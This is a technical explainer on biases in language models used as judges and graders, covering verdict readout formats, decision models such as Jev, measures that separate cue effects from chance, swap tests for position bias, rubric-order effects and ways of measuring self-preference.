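# Self-preference, position and sycophancy biases in language models used as judges and graders

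## What a model judge is and how its verdict is read out

A model judge is a language model used to score an output or choose among several. The outputs mostly come from other language models and include answers to questions, summaries, code and the proposed actions of a software agent. Judges are useful for open-ended work, such as a travel post about Hawaii, because a program has no answer key to check it against and human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of model judges. The best judge it tested, OpenAI's GPT-4, agreed with human raters in over 80% of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

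GPT-4 is long out of date as a judge, but the practice of using models as judges has spread. Benchmark authors use them to grade answers, and leaderboard operators use them to rank models. Developers also use the judge's score as a reward in training, which moves the trained model toward whatever scores well. In best-of-N sampling, a system produces N answers to one question and keeps the one the judge rates highest. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, points out that such jobs can call a judge thousands of times per batch, so speed and price start to matter as much as accuracy. More recently, developers have used judges to decide whether an agent's proposed command should run. NDTV Profit's *What Is Jev?* lists this among the uses of Jev, a model discussed later in this section.

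### Two tasks

In pairwise judging, the judge chooses the better of two answers to the same question. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) includes an example adapted from an earlier benchmark. One answer is that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, and the other is that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. The judge should pick the first.

In pointwise grading, the judge sees a single answer and gives it a score or a pass/fail mark. For example, a judge shown only the claim that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 should return a low score, such as 1 out of 5, or "fail". Some pointwise tasks also give the judge outside material. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes two such tasks. In one, the judge decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer, and in the other, whether the final answer in a reply matches a trusted reference.

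Pointwise grading needs only one call per answer, while the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models (10 models make 45 pairs per question, 100 models make 4,950). But Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. The two tasks can also give different results. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 questions with two good answers each, and ran every comparison and every score 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant, yet the same judges still picked winners in pairwise mode. A pairwise verdict is therefore weak evidence of a real difference when the answers are close, which is also when an irrelevant feature is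 most likely to decide the verdict.

### From network to verdict

In every format, software first places the instructions, the question and the answer or answers in a prompt and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network processes the tokens layer by layer. At the last position it produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which holds what the network has extracted from the prompt for its next step. In an ordinary language model, an output layer then turns the hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The formats differ mainly in how the verdict is then read out.

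**Generated text with an explanation.** Software picks a token according to the logits, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again, repeating this until the text is complete. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so a verdict at the end depends on the explanation as well as on the answers. The user sees both the explanation and the verdict. In one written verdict from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two assistants' explanations of how bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. It wrote that the first answer was repetitive and lacked clear examples, and that the second gave three. This format takes more computation because every token requires another pass through the network, and the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested wrote explanations of 90 to 540 tokens. Some current models also generate hidden reasoning before the visible text, so the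 user doesn't see everything the verdict depends on.

**A single generated label** is the simplest restricted verdict, meaning a verdict that can only be one of a fixed set of labels, a number or a probability, with no free text. The prompt asks for only "A" or "B". The model generates its answer in the way just described, but software stops it after the label. The user sees only the letter and can't tell whether the other label was nearly as likely. Some testers also ask the model to state a probability, as Subramanian did with the chat models in his comparison. The model generates that figure as text too, so it may not equal the probability with which the network would produce the label.

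**The probabilities of the label tokens.** Here software skips the writing and reads the logits of "A" and "B" directly. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}$$

With a logit of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73 for A and 0.27 for B. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same result. Many systems first divide the logits by a constant called the temperature, fitted on separate data so that the probabilities better match the observed rate of correct answers. A temperature of 2 would lower A's probability from 0.73 to 0.62 without changing the winner.

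The formula ignores every token other than A and B, though the network usually gives those other tokens some probability. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which tested two open chat models on 37 datasets, the median probability on the valid option codes was 0.997 for Qwen3.8-27B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-E4B, so other tokens usually received almost none. This may not hold for every model and prompt. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier evidence that the option with the highest first-token probability can differ from the one a chat model would go on to write.

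For pointwise grading, software does the same with the tokens for the levels of a scale. It can report the most probable level, or the expected score, in which each level counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k \, p_k$$

Suppose the levels 1 to 5 receive probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The most probable level is 4, while the expected score is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.60 + 1.25 = 3.70. Some systems count levels from zero, as *Chinese Decision* (2026) does, and would return 2.70 for the same distribution. In *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) used 36 graded scales to test nine models that return probabilities over options. The most probable levels fell on fewer steps of the scale than the correct labels did. For most of the models, the average probabilities were still spread out, and keeping only the most probable level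 discards that spread.

**A score head.** Developers can remove the output layer over the vocabulary and put in its place a layer that returns one number. If $h$ is the hidden state, the score is $r = w \cdot h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights. The user sees a bare number such as 3.2, which has no natural unit and means little until it stands beside another score from the same model. Most reward models, the models whose scores developers use to train other models, have this form. To turn two scores into a preference, practitioners use the Bradley–Terry formula, which comes from the statistics of paired comparisons:

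$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 again give 0.73, because the formula is equivalent to the two-label softmax. Developers train the network on pairs of answers in which people preferred one, adjusting the weights until the preferred answer tends to get the higher reward.

Although the formulas are similar, the two methods give the network different input. In pairwise judging, both logits come from one prompt that contains both answers. A score head normally reads each answer in a separate run, so the order of the answers cannot affect the scores. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their bias tests partly because five of the nine tests alter the order of the answers or refer to them by label. Other tendencies of the underlying language model can still affect the score.

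### Decision models

The newest format is the decision model, which receives some material, a question about it and a list of allowed answers. It returns a probability for each answer in one pass and writes no text. The format appeared on September 15, 2026, when TypeSafe released Jev and called it a "System One model", after Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Researchers also use the terms "typed decision model" and "direct-decision model". *GLiDE* (2026), which describes one of these models, gives the example of a parcel that arrived damaged, with two photos attached. Asked what a support agent should do next, the model should return 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking the customer for more information.

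Jev accepts three kinds of question, which Deußer and colleagues describe in detail. A Choice has up to 255 options, a Score has 2 to 10 ordered levels and returns the expected level, and a Noul is a yes/no question that returns the probability of yes. Pairwise judging uses a Choice with two options, and pointwise grading uses a Score or a Noul. A caller can put several questions about the same material in one request, and the model answers each without access to its other answers.

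Open decision models show how the probabilities are computed, and the methods are mostly standard. One design places a special marker token at each option, reads a single number at each marker and applies a softmax across them. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) calls this a typed decision head. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) keeps the language model's own output layer and applies the softmax only to the rows that belong to the option labels, which is the label-token method. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) describes the same softmax with a fitted temperature. The typed decision head does not seem to improve accuracy by itself. Tang and Zheng, who reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release, cite one comparison in which that head and the ordinary output layer both reached an accuracy of 0.761 with the same base model, data and training budget.

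Training sets decision models apart. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, contrasts chat models, which developers tune toward responses that human raters prefer, with Jev, which TypeSafe trained for calibrated probabilities. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with a probability of 0.8 are right. Developers can encourage this with a scoring rule that gives the model its best average score when it reports the true probabilities. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, cautions that calibration describes groups of decisions and guarantees nothing about any single one.

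Most decision models start out as ordinary language models. Of the eight that Lukassen and colleagues tested, five come from the Qwen family of chat and base models. One of these, Perplexity Decider, is Qwen3.8-27B with a decision head in place of its text output. Jev may be the exception. TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture and denies that it is a large language model, so outsiders cannot tell how much it shares with one.

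Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. In Subramanian's tests of 14 decision models, five were statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 without reasoning on all five benchmarks that compare two or four answers. In late 2026, decision models are therefore a serious alternative to chat models that write out their reasons, but anyone choosing a judge has to consider what is lost without those reasons.

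### What a restricted verdict can and cannot remove

A disposition is a stable tendency in a model's behavior that comes from its training. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The network learns regularities of that text, plausibly including what tends to appear alongside citations, assured phrasing and claims of wide agreement. Developers then adjust the same weights using example conversations and ratings of responses. Where raters reward agreement, warmth or confidence, this chat training strengthens the model's tendency to produce them. A model that has learned to produce such features may also treat them as signs of quality when it judges. These tendencies are spread through the weights rather than held in a separate module, and the model uses the same weights to write a page of text or a one-letter verdict.

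Restricting the verdict removes the text the judge would otherwise write, but much the same network computes the verdict. A question throughout this subject is therefore which influences the restriction can remove.

When a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the explanation can affect the verdict. An opening sentence that praises answer B makes a final verdict for B more likely, and if that sentence was sampled at random, the verdict is partly random too. The explanation can also go off topic, break the required format or end in a refusal. These problems cannot occur if the judge generates no text.

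Other influences are already present in the hidden state before the first token appears. For example, with logits of 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the probability of A is 0.73. If adding a sentence to the prompt claiming that 90% of people prefer B raises B's logit by 0.8, the probability of A falls to 0.55. A judge that returns only the more probable label still returns A, so the user can't see the influence. If the sentence raises B's logit by 1.2 instead, the probability of A falls to 0.45 and the label changes to B. Cutting off the judge's text prevents neither shift and changes only what the user can observe. The user can see both shifts in the probabilities, but only the second in the label. A written explanation might mention the 90% claim or cite some other reason.

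Restricting a judge to a verdict can also make it less accurate, because a judge that works through the problem step by step may find that the popular answer is wrong. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs judged mostly on correctness, Subramanian found that the small chat model Qwen3.5-4B picked the right answer 65.6% of the time when it gave only a verdict and 84.0% when it could reason first. Removing the written reasoning might therefore make some biases worse.

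Score heads and decision models are only roughly the same network as the chat model they came from, because developers usually train the whole network further, which can weaken a disposition or add one. If a decision model resists flattery better than its original chat model, the cause may be that training rather than the absence of generated text. To isolate the effect of the format, a tester has to hold the weights fixed and change only the readout. Comparisons between different products cannot do this. Lukassen and colleagues found biases in all eight decision models they tested, but they state that their design cannot separate the effects of training and format.

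### Bias, chance and lack of skill

A wrong verdict does not always show bias. Under the counterfactual definition used here, a judge is biased with respect to a feature if its verdict changes when that feature changes and everything relevant to quality stays the same. The feature that a tester adds or alters is called the cue. Examples include the order of two answers, an invented citation, and a sentence about what most people prefer. Testing for bias this way does not require knowing which answer is better, because the tester compares the same judge's verdicts with and without the change.

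Chance complicates this comparison, because a judge may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. Lukassen and colleagues sent the same prompts twice to five language models from 2026. On one set of questions, the models repeated between 90.7% and 98.2% of their verdicts. Yagubyan found with his two older models that setting the randomness of the sampling to zero reduces these changes but does not eliminate them. Small numerical differences in how a provider's servers batch and round their calculations may be enough to change a close verdict. Six of the eight decision models repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts. Such consistency is useful, but it does not rule out bias, since a judge that always prefers the answer in first place is also perfectly consistent.

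Yagubyan's headline figure, a 13.6% flip rate, is the average share of the 50 trials for a question that went against the majority verdict. This differs from the chance that two trials disagree. If one trial in five goes against the majority, two random trials disagree 32% of the time. He also shuffled the order of the answers between trials, so part of the 13.6% may come from position rather than chance. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of judges for software code, distinguishes how far an inserted cue shifts the verdicts from how far they vary when the same case is repeated under a fixed prompt.

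Excess puts the two together. It is the share of verdicts that a cue changes beyond the share that change when the same prompt is sent again. Lukassen and colleagues write it as

$$E = (1 - RR) - (1 - CR) = CR - RR$$

where RR, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the cue is added, and CR, the consistency rate, is the share that stay the same on a plain repetition. Suppose a tester has 200 prompts. She sends each one twice, and 12 verdicts differ, or 6%. She then adds the sentence about the 90% who prefer B, and 44 verdicts differ from the first round, or 22%. RR is 0.78, CR is 0.94 and the excess is 0.16: the cue changed 16 verdicts in a hundred beyond chance.

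Without the subtraction, a tester can rank judges in the wrong order. A judge that changes 12% of its verdicts under a cue looks worse than one that changes 9%. But if the first also changes 10% on repetition and the second changes none, their excesses are 2 and 9 points, and the second is the biased one. The measure somewhat understates the bias of an erratic judge, because a random change can undo one that the cue caused. A small excess can also arise by chance, so Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points, a threshold they admit is a judgment call. For a cue that *should* change the verdict, such as an error planted in the better answer, the formula has to be reversed, because the unchanged verdicts are the faulty ones.

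Lack of skill is a different failure from bias. A judge that cannot do the mathematics may choose the wrong proof every time, whatever cues surround it, and its excess will be zero. To detect this, a tester needs a reference label, an outside standard for which answer is better, which can be a verified solution, a human label or a panel's judgment. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, with the answers in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when it also saw a reference solution. Later judges are far better, but a reference answer still helps. With one in the prompt, eleven of Subramanian's 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, where none had exceeded 84.6% without one.

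It is not always clear whether a judge errs because it lacks knowledge or because it defers to an answer it is shown. GPT-4 could solve at least one of the problems it misjudged when given the problem alone, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that the answers it was shown had misled it. This looks more like deference than missing knowledge. Both failures lower accuracy, but a test that varies the answers shown can distinguish them.

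The same 2023 paper drew research attention to three biases in model judges. Position bias is a change of verdict caused by where an answer appears in the prompt; verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers; and self-enhancement bias, now more often called self-preference, is a judge's favoring of its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. To test verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each list with a reworded copy of itself. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, GPT-4 only 8.7%. The 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested tend to mark padding down. Self-preference was harder to test this way, because Zheng and colleagues saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than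 human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher, but the data were few and they declined to call it a bias.

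## Testing whether the order of the answers changes the verdict

Position bias is the easiest bias to test, because a tester can swap two answers without changing their wording. The usual method, the swap test, shows the judge every pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues ran it in 2023 and found that most of their judges favored the answer shown first. Results for later judges vary much more, partly because the judges themselves differ and partly because of which pairs testers choose and how they count the results.

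### The swap test step by step

1. Collect pairs of answers like those the judge will face in use, and give the two answers in each pair fixed names, such as X and Y.
2. Have the judge compare them with X in the first slot, then with Y in the first slot. Nothing else in the prompt changes.
3. Send some of the prompts again unchanged, to measure how often the verdict changes by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend at least three independent runs with caching switched off, since a cached reply is just the old verdict and makes any judge look perfectly repeatable.
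4. Translate each verdict from a slot into an answer. When Y comes first, "A" is a vote for Y. A script that skips this step counts a judge that always picks the first slot as perfectly consistent.
5. Compute the consistency, the direction of the inconsistent verdicts and the excess.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders and may not declare a tie.

| Outcome over the two orders | Pairs | Verdicts for the first slot | Verdicts for the second slot |
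|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer wins twice | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The first slot wins twice | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| The second slot wins twice | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 80 |

Consistency is 60%, so swapping the order of the answers changes 40 verdicts in 100. The first slot wins 120 of 200 verdicts, which is also 60%, but the match is a coincidence. If repeating the comparison in the same order changes 12 verdicts in 100, swapping changes 40 − 12 = 28 percentage points more than repetition does.

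The inconsistent pairs also show a direction, 30 against 10. If the judge had no preference for either slot, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. The two measures are linked. If *f* is the share of inconsistent pairs and *d* is the share of those that go to the first slot, then without ties

$$P(\text{first slot}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + f\,(d - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

In the example this is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6. If the 40 inconsistent pairs had split 20 to 20, the first slot would have won exactly half the verdicts. A tester who counted only how often each slot won would then have called the judge unbiased, even though the excess would still be 28 points. A judge could produce this pattern by favoring the first slot on one kind of question and the second slot on another.

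The literature has several names for these quantities. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines position consistency as how often a judge selects the same answer after a swap, conflict rate as the percentage of disagreement after a swap, and preference fairness as how much a judge favors one position. Norman and colleagues use "position bias" for the distance between the first slot's share and one half, which would be 0.10 here. They take the absolute value, so the figure doesn't show which slot the judge prefers.

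Ties complicate all of these. In *FiRE* (2026), which covers judges of machine translation, the older open model Qwen2.5-72B was consistent on 65.5% of pairs when it judged faithfulness and 61.5% when it judged fluency. These rates are similar, but the model called more than half of the pairs equally faithful and only 5.8% equally fluent. On fluency, it chose the second translation 62.0% of the time and the first 32.2%. Other testers record every inconsistent pair as a tie. Under this rule, *WARP* (2026) reports tie rates of 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 and up to 71% for DeepSeek V3.2, and treats a higher rate as a sign of stronger position bias. A tie rate alone can't establish position bias, because chance also makes verdicts inconsistent and some answers are equally good.

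A hundred pairs are enough to detect a large bias. If chance changes and order changes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the excess of 28 points runs from about 16 to 40 points. Detecting a smaller bias takes many more pairs. If 14% of verdicts change on a swap and 6% on repetition, the excess is 8 points, and a tester would need roughly 750 pairs for the interval to lie entirely above the 5-point threshold that Lukassen and colleagues use. They also run a permutation test. If order has no effect, a swapped prompt is just another repetition, so the "swapped" and "repeated" labels on the replies are interchangeable. Software exchanges these labels at random within each pair 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data produce an excess as large as the real one.

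### Separating content from position

A judge that returns probabilities gives the tester more to work with. The log-odds of a verdict are $\log(p/(1-p))$, which for two labels is just the difference between their logits. Suppose the log-odds for slot A are +1.0 when X is in it and +0.2 when Y is in it. Call the pull of the slot *b* and the advantage of X's content *c*. The content counts for slot A in the first order and against it in the second:

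$$b + c = 1.0, \qquad b - c = 0.2$$

The position effect *b* is therefore 0.6 and the content effect *c* is 0.4. Slot A's probability of winning is 0.73 in the first order and 0.55 in the second, so the judge picks slot A both times and the labels alone don't show which answer it prefers. Without the position effect, X would win with a probability of 0.60. A tester who had tried only the first order would have seen 0.73 and couldn't have told how much of it was due to X's content rather than its position.

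Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that this separation also holds when the model allows ties. The tie probability cancels out of the log-odds, so ambiguous pairs don't affect the result. (Their parameters are half the size of those above, because they add each effect to one answer's logit and subtract it from the other's.) Their method also works with judges that return only labels, by pooling evidence from many swapped pairs. On 1,000 simulated comparisons, it estimated a position effect of 0.01 for a judge built to be unbiased and 1.40 for one built to favor the first slot. When they gave the method only one order per pair, its estimates stayed wrong.

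The method assumes that a judge's position effect is the same on every pair. A tester can't check this with a single pair, because two equations in two unknowns always have a solution. With many pairs, the tester can compute *b* for each and see whether it stays roughly constant.

If the position effect *b* and the content effect *c* add together in log-odds, swapping the answers changes the verdict only when the position effect is larger. A judge with *b* = 0.6 reverses itself on a pair with *c* = 0.4 but not on one with *c* = 2.0, where it would favor the better answer with a probability of 0.88 without the position effect. A judge can therefore be very inconsistent on close pairs and almost perfectly consistent on pairs with a clear winner. Among the decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, cues of most kinds reversed 30% of the verdicts given with a probability below 0.6,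 but only 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9.

### Why measured position bias varies so much

In *Judging the Judges*, one of the largest studies of position bias before the current generation of models, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. Their three metrics were repetition stability, position consistency and preference fairness, which cover the chance, consistency and direction that the swap test measures. They concluded that chance does not explain the bias and that it differs considerably by judge and by task. The gap in quality between the answers strongly influenced the bias, while the length of the answers and other parts of the prompt had only a weak influence. The effect of the quality gap follows from the rule above, since a small gap means a small content effect.

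Norman and colleagues followed in March and April 2026 with a study of 21 judges from nine providers and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, the share of wins for the answer shown first differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, the largest difference in the study. Qwen 3 8B also had the highest repeatability, 0.992 out of 1, a combination that Norman and colleagues call the consistency–bias paradox.

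Some of the smaller values are hard to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the answers were swapped. Without ties, that could move the first slot's share by at most 0.039, but the reported figure is 0.057. Ties, or differences between the runs behind the two figures, may explain the discrepancy. Even so, a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between judges probably means little.

The results also depended on the benchmark. Across the 16 judges tested on both, the median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench. One plausible reason is that a judge that can solve the problem can easily tell the right answer from the wrong one, whereas the answers look similar to a judge that can't, so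 it falls back on position. If so, how close two answers are depends partly on which model is judging them.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 in the MT-Bench audit. But when Zhang and colleagues tested it on SummEval, a collection of news summaries, it chose the second slot in 794 (87%) of the 908 comparisons they classed as biased. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no position effect on the same data. The two Haiku results don't have to conflict, because the first covers all verdicts and the second covers only those that order affected. If a judge were inconsistent on 10% of pairs and chose the second slot in 87% of those, that slot's overall share would rise by less than 4 points. Two summaries of one article may also be harder to tell apart than two chat answers, in which case Haiku's slot preference would decide more of the verdicts on SummEval.

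Lukassen and colleagues, however, found almost no position bias in five chat models from 2026. When they swapped the answers in 439 pairs, the excess was at most 6 points for each model. All eight decision models in the same study were biased by position. Two older OpenAI judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, had excesses of 37 and 21 points on the same prompts, so easy pairs can't fully explain the newer chat models' low bias. The improvement on this material looks real, but the result covers only those five models, which include Claude Haiku 5.5 rather than the 4.5 that did badly on SummEval.

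The settings also differed. Lukassen and colleagues had their chat models write a short explanation before the verdict, and two of them also reasoned in hidden text. Norman and colleagues switched hidden reasoning off to keep the judges comparable. Results from multiple-choice questions suggest that reasoning before answering affects position bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct option through all four places and compared accuracy at the best and worst place. With five worked examples and a direct answer, the gap for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 10.1 points. When the examples included reasoning before the answer, it was 1.0. The average gap across the eight models also shrank, but GPT-5.2's grew from 2.2 to 8.1 points. Choosing the correct option isn't the same task as comparing two open-ended answers, so these results support written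 reasoning only as a partial protection.

The gap can also differ between languages. When Li and colleagues had GPT-5.2 reason step by step without examples, its gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. A developer who will use a judge in Chinese should therefore run the swap test in Chinese.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of a judge's inconsistency often matter least for ranking models, so total inconsistency is a poor proxy for the judge's quality. This is reasonable when each model appears equally often in each slot, because position then mostly adds noise, but it fails when some models appear in one slot more often than the other. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) reanalyzes MT-Bench data in which judges on average favored the second slot. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, appeared in that slot far more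 often than in the first, and the reverse was true of LLaMA-13B, so the layout helped Claude-v1 and hurt LLaMA-13B. Adding more comparisons with the same layout would make the ranking look more certain without correcting the error.

### Pointwise grading and the order of the rubric

Pointwise grading has no second answer to swap, but the prompt often includes a rubric that lists the scores with a description of each, so choosing a score resembles answering a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether six open models pick some places in the list more often than others. They presented a five-point rubric in ten orders, which were 1-2-3-4-5, 5-4-3-2-1 and the four rotations of each. Each score appears twice in each place, so a judge whose choices depend only on the descriptions should pick each place 20% of the time.

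Most of the six models favored some positions over others. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All six models received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depended on the model. The judges wrote feedback before giving a score, but this did not prevent the bias. When Xu and colleagues added an instruction to ignore the order of the options, the position effect fell only to 0.99 of its original strength. Asking for a step-by-step check lowered it only to 0.92.

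The order of the criteria also affects the scores. Many prompts ask for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Xu and colleagues rotated the criteria, this time with no feedback allowed, and found that order had a significant effect in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the most extreme case, the average score for one criterion moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale depending on its position in the list.

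Differences of this size can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers per prompt, once with the rubric in its usual order and once with scores averaged over all ten orders. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias explains only part of this. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least position bias, had a different winner on 21% to 38% of prompts, and Xu and colleagues attribute such reversals partly to variation in the scores of single answers. Whole-number scores from a single rubric order also leave many answers tied, and averaging over ten orders can break those ties. Still, this seemingly cosmetic change would often lead best-of-N sampling to keep a different answer.

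### What causes the bias

Researchers have proposed two main explanations, the first of which concerns the labels. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023; not the group behind MT-Bench) studied 20 now-outdated models. They traced most of the bias to a prior for certain label tokens, meaning that a model might give "A" more probability than "B" before the content of the options comes into play. In the terms used above, the prior adds a constant to one label's logit, a fixed effect that the swap test can separate from content. The researchers estimated the prior by rearranging the options on a small number of questions, then removed it from the model's predictions on the rest.

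An ordinary swap test always labels the first answer A, so it can't distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position. A tester can separate the two by also running the prompt with the first answer labeled B and the second labeled A. The label is the cause if the advantage moves with the letter, and something about the order is the cause if the advantage stays with the first position.

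The second explanation concerns how the network processes the prompt. In nearly all current language models, attention is causal, meaning that each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The network can therefore use the first answer when processing the second, but not the reverse. Models also encode the position of each token, often in a way that gives nearby text more weight. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyzes both effects mathematically. Causal attention favors early tokens, and this advantage grows from layer to layer, while the position encoding can favor recent ones. The balance between these opposing effects could help explain why some judges prefer the first slot and others the second.

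Experiments also provide good evidence that attention and position encoding cause the bias. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed both in existing models without retraining them. They let the tokens of each document attend to the other documents in both directions, and ordered the documents by the model's own attention values instead of their position in the prompt. The output then no longer depended on the input order, and performance improved on several tasks, including judging.

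However, the 2026 chat models whose verdicts hardly change with answer order presumably still use causal attention, so architecture can't be the full explanation. Training, written reasoning or both must be able to counteract its effect. Both proposed causes act while the network processes the prompt or computes its first output token, so restricting the verdict removes neither.

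## Measuring self-preference apart from answer quality

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or it may write better ones. Testers can check for position bias by swapping the order of two answers, but replacing the judge's answer with another model's changes the content as well as the author. Researchers therefore compare the judge's verdicts with a baseline, such as reference labels, its verdicts on other models' answers, or other judges' verdicts on the same answer.

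To see how the measures differ, suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions. It picks its own answer in 70 pairs, while reference labels favor its answer in 60.

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Its own answer is worse | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

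### Win rates

The simplest measure is the own-answer win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer:

$$W = \frac{\text{own answers picked}}{\text{comparisons}} = \frac{70}{100} = 0.70$$

Comparing how often a judge prefers its own answers with an even split needs no reference labels, but it mixes bias with quality. A judge that picks its own answers 70% of the time appears to favor itself by 20 points. If its answers are actually better 60% of the time, 10 of those points reflect quality and only the other 10 reflect bias.

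The same doubt applies to the self-preference effect of 73.3 percentage points in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026). The study collected definitions from five English dictionaries and four language models, and had the same four models judge 8,000 blind comparisons of the definitions. The judges also picked the first definition 65.7% of the time and agreed with one another only moderately. Piaget and his coauthors chose definitions as a neutral testbed, but the competing definitions may not have been equally good, so some of the 73.3 points could reflect clearer definitions.

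*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) applies two fairness measures to models that screen résumés. Statistical parity generally compares how often a decision-maker selects members of two groups. Equal opportunity compares those rates only among qualified members, so it partly accounts for quality. The models favored résumés they had written themselves over equivalent ones written by humans, even after controls for content quality, and the preference grew with model size.

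### The gap from reference labels

A more direct correction is to subtract the win rate that the answers deserve. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge that supplies the reference labels:

$$\text{DBG} = W_{\text{judge}} - W_{\text{labels}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

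Here $\delta$ is the difference in quality between the two answers, $b$ is the judge's bias toward its own answer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function used in the Bradley–Terry formula. In the example, the score is 0.70 − 0.60, or 10 points.

The judges in this study could answer only with set labels. The winner of each pair was the answer whose label had the higher probability, averaged over both orders. Three older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) voted on the reference labels.

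Comparing a judge with the labels instead of with another judge can reverse the conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 52.3% of pairs. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of the same pairs, which makes Qwen look slightly biased toward itself. But Qwen's answer was labeled better in 54.5% of pairs, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points.

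Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes, all with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. They concluded that larger judges are less biased.

Random error is another possible explanation. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers are labeled better in only 8% of pairs, its DBG score will be 42 points without any self-preference. The score subtracts the times a judge wrongly rejects its own answer from the times it wrongly picks it, which in the example is 15 minus 5, or 10. Random errors therefore raise the score of a judge whose answers are mostly worse and lower the score of one whose answers are mostly better.

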